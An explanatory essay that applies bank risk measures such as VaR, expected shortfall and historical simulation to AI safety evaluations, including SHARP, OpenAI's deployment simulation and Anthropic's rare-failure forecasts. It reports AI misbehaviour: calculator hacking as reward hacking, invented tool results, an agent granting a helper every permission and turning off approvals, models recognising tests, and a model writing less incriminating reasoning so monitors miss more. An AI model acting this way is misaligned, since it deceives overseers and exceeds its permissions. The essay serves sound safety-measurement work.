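| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Accurate model | 98% model | 97% model |
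|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A year of data is too short to distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones reliably. If regulators rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of those with three times the correct rate of exceptions (3% of days instead of 1%). Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce the false rejections to 1.4% but accept 37.5% of the inaccurate models. No cut-off makes both errors rare, so the committee has a yellow middle zone (called amber in the current text) in which a bank can explain its exceptions. The error rates above assume that the days are independent, but a single bad week can produce several exceptions.

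The test uses only the number of exceptions. Two banks with three exceptions each are both in the green zone, even if one lost slightly more than its VaR on those days and the other lost fifty times as much. The count also can't show whether a bank has deliberately understated its VaR, which was an issue in JPMorgan's 2012 loss.

The committee still backtests VaR, even though ES, the average size of the losses in the tail, now sets the capital. *In-depth introduction*, a Risk.net article, notes that this combination looks odd to some. *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reports that the mathematician Paul Embrechts objected that ES cannot be properly backtested at all and argued for keeping VaR.

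Expected shortfall is hard to backtest partly because few days provide the relevant data. Every day shows whether the loss exceeded the VaR forecast, which has a 1% probability if the model is accurate. To check expected shortfall, the regulator would need to check the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, or only about six days a year. If the excess of each loss over the VaR at that level follows an exponential distribution, which has a fairly mild tail, the average of six excesses has a standard error of about 41% of its true value. The error is larger with heavier tails.

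The other part is theoretical. To compare two forecasters, a statistician wants a penalty that is lowest on average for the one who reports the truth. For VaR, this penalty is c for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 − c for each dollar by which it falls short. No such penalty exists for ES alone. Statisticians have since found penalties for scoring a VaR and an ES forecast together, so Embrechts's objection now looks too strong as a claim about what is possible. The shortage of data remains.

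The Basel Committee kept VaR for losses from borrowers who default, which banks measure over a year at a 99.9% confidence level, because an ES at that level "might be too unstable". It also exempted these models from backtesting. A loss expected once in a thousand years gives banks almost no data to check a model against. A developer who wants to bound an agent's rarest failures has much the same problem, but can run the agent many times a year.

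### Is the mean enough?

For many agents, expected shortfall turns out to be the mean in different units. Suppose an agent causes a loss of fixed size L with probability p and otherwise does no harm. If p is smaller than the tail fraction a, the worst fraction a of runs contains every failure, and harmless runs make up the rest. So

ES = pL/a.

The mean loss is pL and the ES is pL/a. Because a is constant, the ES adds no information to the mean and ranks agents in the same order. With p = 0.001, L = 1,000 and a = 0.025, the mean is 1, the ES is 40 and the VaR is 0. The ES is still the mean divided by a when failures vary in severity, as long as no run has a negative loss and the fraction of harmful runs is less than a.

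The ES of 40 can also mislead an operator that uses it as a reserve for an agent like this, because the loss, if it happens, is 1,000. A large bank can treat ES as a reserve because it holds thousands of positions whose losses partly offset each other. A small company with one agent would do better to ask whether it could survive the full loss, L.

A tail measure adds information when some of the harm falls outside the worst fraction a of runs. The two agents from the first section both have a mean loss of $1. Agent A loses $10 in 10% of runs, so the worst 2.5% of its runs all lose $10, and its ES is $10. Agent B loses $10,000 in one run in 10,000, and its ES is $40. ES sensibly ranks B as riskier, although the means are equal. VaR ranks them in the wrong order, with $10 for A and $0 for B.

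A separate measure of tail losses adds even more in trading, where profits count as negative losses. Profits offset losses in the mean, so a trading strategy with a good mean, like that of Capital Decimation Partners, can have almost any tail. Most agent tests record harm and no offsetting profit, so the main reason traders need a separate tail measure does not apply to these tests.

When the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, ES can be less informative than the mean. For Gray Swan's cheating rates, a 97.5% ES would be 0.32 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheats in 0.8% of runs, and 1 for every model that cheats in more than 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, would therefore tie with Grok 4.7, at 50.9%.

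For rare failures, the main difficulty is estimating p and L. After 300 clean runs, the estimated mean and ES are both zero, but by the rule of three p could still be as high as 1%. If L is known to be 1,000, that would make the mean 10 and the ES 400. If nobody has seen the failure, L is probably a guess as well. A better summary of the 300 runs doesn't help, because they contain no failures from which to estimate p or L. Estimating p with a standard error of about a third of its value takes roughly ten failures, or 10,000 runs if p is 0.1%.

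### SHARP: ranking language models by their worst answers

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied expected shortfall to the social harm in language models' answers. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three other language models, or in some cases the same ones, grade each answer. The graders rated bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems and factual unreliability. For each of these, a formula combines the three grades into a number h between 0 and 1, with extra weight on the most severe grade. The overall score of an answer is

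−log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄),

which is 0 for a harmless answer and grows quickly as any h approaches 1. The main result for each model is the 95% ES of this score, or the average over its worst 45 or so answers.

| Model, in order of mean | Mean score | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
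| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The paper's results give little support to its claim that averages hide large differences in the tail. The rankings by mean risk and by expected shortfall (ES) differ only in the order of two adjacent models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose 95% intervals overlap widely on both measures. The paper gives gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of a decision that the tail would reverse, but its table ranks them seventh and eighth on both measures. The abstract mentions models with similar average risk and more than twofold differences in tail exposure, but among the models whose means are within 10% of each other, the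 largest difference in ES is 13%.

Abhishek and colleagues recommend excluding models whose ES exceeds a chosen limit. The first five models in the table would pass either an ES limit of 4 or a limit of 0.6 on the mean.

The worst 5% of answers account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean score, but only about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Claude is the safer model, and its harm is concentrated in a few prompts, which a developer could look up and work on. If models continue to get safer, a larger share of their harm will fall within the worst 5%, and expected shortfall will get closer to the mean divided by 0.05.

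The ES is also less certain than the mean. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval extends about 7% either side of the mean, but about 20% either side of the ES. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The study sampled one answer to each prompt, so it did not measure the rare bad answers a prompt might produce on another attempt. It also gave low scores to refusals, which may be safe but useless. Two of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the models tested.

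A bank's ES is an average of dollar amounts, which has a plain meaning. Abhishek and colleagues present their scores as meaningful only in order, so a higher score means more harm but a doubled score need not mean twice as much. An average, however, depends on the size of the gaps between scores. The paper also reports the 95% ES without the logarithm, on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale Qwen3 235B comes out slightly safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.967 against 0.971), but with the logarithm it comes out slightly worse, even though both calculations use the same answers and grades.

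## OpenAI's deployment simulation: replaying past conversations through a new model

A bank needs a distribution of losses for the portfolio it holds today, but that portfolio may be a few hours old and have no history of gains and losses. Many banks therefore use historical simulation. The bank takes a past trading day, applies that day's percentage changes in share prices, interest rates and exchange rates to today's markets, and calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost. Repeating this for 500 past days gives 500 possible results. The 99% VaR is the sixth-worst result, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is the average of roughly the worst 12 or 13.

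Historical simulation can reveal risks that have never appeared in a portfolio's own returns. Capital Decimation Partners had no crash in its eight-year record, but an analyst who repriced its puts using the market changes of 19 October 1987 would have found a loss larger than its capital. The analyst would have missed this loss if the historical data had started in 1988.

OpenAI now tests AI models in a similar way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replays old ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model. The conversations correspond to the past trading days and the new model to today's portfolio.

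### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and discard the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
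3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and have another model apply it to every new reply. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to GPT-5.4's real replies and compare the rates.

The result is a forecast because step 1 chooses conversations at random. Most safety tests use prompts written or selected to provoke bad answers, so their failure rates don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. With random sampling, nobody has to think of a dangerous situation in advance either, as long as users have already produced it.

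Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The sample leaves out conversations that include file attachments or come from business accounts, outside software that calls the models directly, or users who don't let OpenAI use their data.

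For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Nobody could have fitted these to the outcomes, but OpenAI did not have them when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

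### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median multiplicative error of 1.5. If a behaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7. The true rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, so an error of this size still separates common behaviours from rare ones. Some of the individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much worse:

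| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

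The forecast for tool results predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking (explained below) predicted a large fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the old model took much less work than the simulation and predicted about as well. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the preregistered statistical test found no overall advantage. The median error, calculated from the paper's figures for each category, is about 1.5 for both methods.

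Williams and colleagues put more weight on the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody can tell which categories they will be in until after the release. Selecting those categories afterwards also removes most of the cases in which "no change" was a good forecast. The result is evidence that the simulation can detect changes, but it doesn't establish that a developer should trust the simulation over last month's rate in any particular category.

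The simulation did better than one of OpenAI's standard tests, which covers nine of the categories and consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the standard test predicted 7. Three of the standard test's six misses were for extremist content, where none of the four models failed the test, so its results could not indicate a rise or a fall.

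In risk management, an underestimate is usually worse than an overestimate. The nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates. The multiplicative error is the same whether a forecast is half the true rate or double it. The Basel backtest counts only the days when losses exceeded the forecast, a convention that would suit safety forecasts better.

To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, apart from sampling noise, but most of the largest errors remained. They therefore came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, and less from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the cause was a separate system for generating replies, which it says it has since fixed. OpenAI had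 already used the method before releasing the next model, and its safety report for that model, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### The discovery of calculator hacking

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models sometimes used the web browser tool to do arithmetic and behaved as if they had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour when it wrote new replies for the old conversations, so those conversations did not need to contain it already.

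Williams and colleagues say the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but they ran it after the release, when they already knew about the behaviour. They call the result limited evidence that the audit would catch other new kinds of misalignment, because calculator hacking was fairly common and is the only new kind they know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. The later forecast for GPT-5.4 also showed that finding a behaviour is easier than measuring it.

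### Why the floor is about 1 in 200,000

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It doesn't derive this number, but the samples from the three earlier models each contain about 200,000 conversations, so one flagged reply in a sample is a rate of about 1 in 200,000.

If a behaviour has a small true rate p, a sample of n replies contains np cases on average, and the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np) of the true rate. With n = 200,000:

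| True rate | Average number of cases | Chance of seeing none | Standard error, relative to the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 in 67,000 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |

At the stated floor, the sample will often miss the behaviour. The second row is the rule of three, and a usable estimate needs roughly the third row. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking probably came from three flagged replies. But chance does not explain why the forecast was so low, because at the true rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 would have contained about 70 such replies.

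Discovering an unlisted behaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will notice any new behaviour that appears at least ten times. With about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and no new behaviour found, they could rule out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, if the assumption is correct.

These rates are low for a single user, but in a service handling a billion messages a day, a behaviour at the floor of 1 in 200,000 would occur 5,000 times a day. Lowering the floor by a factor of ten takes ten times as many replies, unless the developer extrapolates from the failures it can see, as Anthropic has tried to do. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

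Like SHARP, the method generates only one reply to each conversation, so it can't distinguish a few conversations that nearly always produce a bad reply from many that occasionally do.

### Old conversations and new uses

Historical simulation gives a bank a low risk estimate if the past days were calm, and it can't include a kind of crisis that hasn't happened yet. Deployment simulation has the same weakness, because a more capable model attracts new kinds of users and tasks, and a new tool creates situations that no old conversation contains. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will emerge only after release and proposes finding them from how users respond.

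Both methods also require a choice of how far back to go. A long history contains more unusual events, while a short one is closer to present conditions. Williams and colleagues used long windows for the earlier models and later suspected that this was a mistake, because the rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next. (OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so not all of this variation came from users.)

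Williams and colleagues also tested the method on much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three recent models. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is a surprisingly small increase for data two or three years old, and it suggests that outside researchers could use the method without access to OpenAI's records.

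Errors were much larger for newer uses of AI. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents as for the rest. A few rates close to zero may have inflated that ratio, but larger errors for agents make sense because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and few resemble an agent's work.

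A developer could oversample the conversations that have caused the most trouble, much as the Basel rules require banks to use data from their worst 12 months. Neither method adds events that are missing from the record.

### Replaying an agent's work with simulated tools

A chat reply often needs only the conversation, but an agent also needs files, programs and network services, which may have changed since the original task. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live versions could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate each tool's responses.

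OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. The simulating model could consult the record of the original task, so that a repeated command got the same response as before. It also had a copy of the code from that time in which to run commands, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judging model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and picked the one it thought was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the difference would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

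A tool response can be convincing but wrong, so this evidence is incomplete. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own past tasks and misbehaved at roughly the same rates as it had in the original tasks.

OpenAI has since applied the method to a more capable agent, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal tasks through both this model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor graded the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). It flagged neither model at grade 4, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000 for each.

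Grading failures by severity comes closer to a trader's distribution of losses than simply counting them does. The gap between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance. But the monitor relied on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehavior.

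### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of records from standard tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. The team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for explicit remarks about being in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from standard alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

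This is a clearer advantage over standard tests than forecast accuracy, but it may not last. In the replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. OpenAI points out that several models produced those records, so the comparison is imperfect. It prefers the judging test, in which the judge mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This exclusion would miss cases where a model recognised the test without writing it down.

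A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always mean the simulation is bad. According to a reply below the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and unexpected file changes are one trigger, and these seem to have the same effect in real use.

### What a single reply leaves out

The method regenerates only one reply, because the user's next message in the recorded conversation was a response to the old model. Historical simulation doesn't usually have this problem, since past share prices did not depend on what one bank holds today. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is plausible for ChatGPT, where they want to predict a proportion of individual replies.

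For an agent, the loss depends on the whole run, and even a low rate of violations per turn adds up. An agent with a 0.063% chance of a serious violation in each turn would have a 3% chance of at least one in 50 turns if the turns were independent, but they generally aren't. Suppose the new agent would give itself wider permissions in its third turn. The simulation could show that action, but not what the agent would do with those permissions in its tenth turn, because the old agent never had them and the recorded conversation continues without them.

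In one flagged case from the GPT-6 Astra replay, a user had asked for an hourly helper that would monitor failing code checks and fix them. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off the requirement for approval of each action, and scheduled it to run. The simulated turn ended before the helper had done anything, so the replay did not include the many actions it could have taken afterwards.

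In some tests, the conversation does continue. In OpenAI's mental health tests of GPT-5.5, simulated users responded to each new reply. But those users were deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

A one-day historical simulation has a similar gap, because it keeps the portfolio fixed and leaves out what the trader would do next. For Lo's second fund, it would have shown the loss from a sudden drop in the share price but not the much larger loss from a long slide, during which the fund would have kept buying.

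## Anthropic's forecasts of failures too rare to appear in a test

Deployment simulation samples one reply per conversation, which is rarely enough to distinguish a conversation with a 1% chance of a harmful reply from one with a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) try to measure that chance. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They measure p for each query in a small evaluation set and use the highest values to forecast the highest p among the many more queries in deployment. The evaluation set does not need to contain any failures.

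A tester can measure p by sampling many answers to the query and counting how many show the behaviour, but this takes a lot of computation when p is small. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, the tester can instead calculate p by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of the sentence. This takes a single pass through the model and works even when p is far too small for sampling to detect.

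### Extending a line through the ten riskiest queries

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Suppose that in an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, the top 10 each have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and the highest is 0.01. Then Q(100) is about 0.001 and Q(1,000) is about 0.01. The developer wants to know Q(100,000).

Extrapolating p directly doesn't work. In this example p grows tenfold when n does, so it would reach 1 at n = 100,000 and 10 at n = 1,000,000, which is impossible for a probability. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score,

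ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score can take any value from minus infinity (p = 0) to plus infinity (p = 1). They then assume that it rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold. Here it rises by 0.41 between n = 100 and n = 1,000, so the forecasts are:

| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 0.01 |
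| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 0.26 |

The real method fits the line to the ten highest scores. In an evaluation set of m queries, the i-th highest score has an estimated frequency S of i/(m + 1). Ordinary least squares then gives the a and b that best fit log S = aψ + b. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast:

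ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

In the example, a is −5.68 and b is −15.58, which gives −0.72 for n = 100,000, as in the table. With only ten points, the slope of the line depends a lot on which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. If the score rose by a quarter less for each tenfold increase in n, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.08 instead of 0.13, and if it rose by a quarter more, the forecast would be 0.19.

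Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under its central theorem, if the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must be one of three types. The Fréchet type applies to heavy tails such as those of market losses, and the reverse Weibull type to many quantities with an upper limit. The Gumbel type covers many distributions in between, including the normal and the exponential. Far into the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a plot of log S against the score is very nearly a straight line.

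Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel type by analogy with training. As developers spend more computing power on training a language model, the logarithm of its average error falls along a roughly straight line. Taking the worst of more and more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line, which is a reasonable guess but not a derivation.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that log S follows a straight line, as the forecast assumes. A normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel type, but its log S keeps bending downward, so a line that fits well over a short stretch is too high further out. If the scores in the example followed a normal curve through the same two measured points, the true value at 1 in 100,000 would be 0.085, not 0.13.

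### Three forecasts from one line

The simplest forecast is the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among n queries and is estimated by Q(n). It matters most when someone who finds a working query can send it repeatedly. The true maximum depends on chance, so it would exceed Q(n) about 63% of the time even if a developer knew Q(n) exactly. Each query has a 1/n chance of reaching Q(n), so the chance that none of the n queries reaches it is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%.

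The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p is above a chosen threshold. To forecast it, the developer finds the n at which the line reaches the threshold. In the example, the line reaches 0.5 at about n = 47 million, so roughly one query in 47 million should produce the behaviour more often than not.

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n queries once:

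1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one query produces a failure, is closest to what an operator of an ordinary service wants to know. It can be high even when each query's probability of failure, p, is low. Among 100,000 queries like those in the example, about 100 have a p of at least 0.01 and another 900 have a p of at least 0.001, so the aggregate risk is at least 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or 85%. If the model answered each of the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation set once, the chance of at least one failure would be only about 3%.

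### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. They measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. These models all date from 2024, so the size of the errors may differ for current models.

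Anthropic's researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared their method with a simpler one they call log-normal. The log-normal method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, so the many safe queries largely determine its forecast of the tail. The table gives each method's average error as a factor, converted from the paper's logarithms. A factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from a separate experiment on misaligned choices.

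| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst query | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

An error of a factor of 47 is large, but most of the probabilities in that row were tiny, because the probability of one exact sentence is very low even for a dangerous query. Confusing one in a trillion with one in fifty trillion makes no difference to a release decision. Jones and colleagues report that the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

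In the headline result, 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth. But with 1,000 queries in the evaluation set and 90,000 in deployment, the average error was a factor of 16. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of about 300 or more on average.

The log-normal method is particularly bad at forecasting the behaviour frequency because slightly underestimating how fast the scores rise leads to a huge overestimate of how many queries it takes to reach the threshold. As the evaluation set grew from 100 queries to 1,000, the log-normal error grew from a factor of about 2,000 to about 11,000, while the error of the line fell slightly. This is good evidence for estimating the tail of a distribution from the highest scores rather than from the bulk of the data.

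The line underestimated the worst query in 34% of the misuse forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Since even the true Q(n) would be an underestimate 63% of the time, the line tends to give forecasts that are too high. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, and OpenAI's largest errors for GPT-5.4 were underestimates.

The exact-sentence measure misses harmful answers that are worded differently, a limitation that Angell and colleagues also point out. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that deployment would contain nothing riskier than the worst query in the evaluation set. When the worst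 query's probability of a harmful answer rose from below 0.5 in the evaluation set to above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

That test is more convincing than the larger ones because it measures something close to what a developer cares about. But a hundred samples are too few to measure a p much below 1%, so the test worked only for queries that were already fairly risky. Better ways to estimate small probabilities, such as the one in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), could give the method more accurate inputs.

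The forecasts can also guide the search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a few queries from a better, more expensive model or on many from a cheaper one. Using the forecasts led to the better choice 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

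### Power-seeking as a multiple-choice question

The experiment on misaligned choices relates more closely to a model's goals. Companies adapt a model to their own use with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether some rare system prompt would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere.

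Anthropic's researchers had the model write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 different tones. It also wrote 107 questions, each with one misaligned answer and one acceptable one. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, which counts as power-seeking. The elicitation probability is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

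The line's forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The errors were closer, at 0.14 and 0.18, when no system prompt in the evaluation set had pushed p above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most useful. When the researchers averaged p over ten questions at a time, the log-normal method was slightly better (0.06 against 0.07). For individual questions, the line underestimated the worst case 24% of the time, and the log-normal method did so about 90% of the time.

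In these tests, the model answered a quiz question with one letter and took no actions. Preferring to draft new policies is also weak evidence of a desire for power. For an agent, p would be the probability that a whole run contains the behaviour. Many different sequences of actions would count, so nobody can calculate p in one pass, and estimating it would take many complete runs from the same starting point.

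The 100,000 prompts also have limited variety. One model wrote them all from one template, with 35 prompts for each of 2,835 combinations of field, tone and style. Jones and colleagues drew the queries for both the evaluation set and the simulated deployment from this pool, deliberately studying only the effect of more queries, not of different ones. Their forecasts covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase.

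### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum, in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of this method come from. For the worst query, they show that

forecast − true value = noise + curvature − missing input type,

plus a remainder that is small for many tails but can be as large as the noise for power-law tails and for scores with an upper limit.

The noise comes from which queries happen to be in the evaluation and deployment sets. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. The highest score in an evaluation set of 1,000 might really be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 score, but the method always treats it as about one in 1,000. On average, this makes the line too steep. When deployment is ten times as large as the evaluation set and the tail is exactly straight, a forecast for 10,000 queries is, on average, about right for 22,000.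 This probably explains part of the tendency to overestimate in Anthropic's results. A different rule for assigning frequencies can remove the average bias, but not the scatter.

Curvature error comes from fitting a straight line to a tail that bends. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the scores rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low. If it is lighter, as in the normal curve example, the forecast is too high.

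The last term arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses an unusual code that makes the model give a harmful answer 90% of the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, while a deployment of a million will contain about 50. If the evaluation set contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and may still fit a line perfectly. By the rule of three, 1,000 queries can rule out only missing types that make up more than about 0.3% of deployment queries.

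A better statistical method can't solve this problem, because the scores on ordinary queries may carry no information about the missing type. Checking that the evaluation data resemble the deployment data doesn't solve it either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by two common similarity measures and still differ by any amount in their tails. A stronger assumption helps, but it has to be justified. For example, if high-scoring queries are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the evaluation set, the developer can forecast for ten times as many queries to allow for the difference.

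### Forecasts that were too low for eleven models

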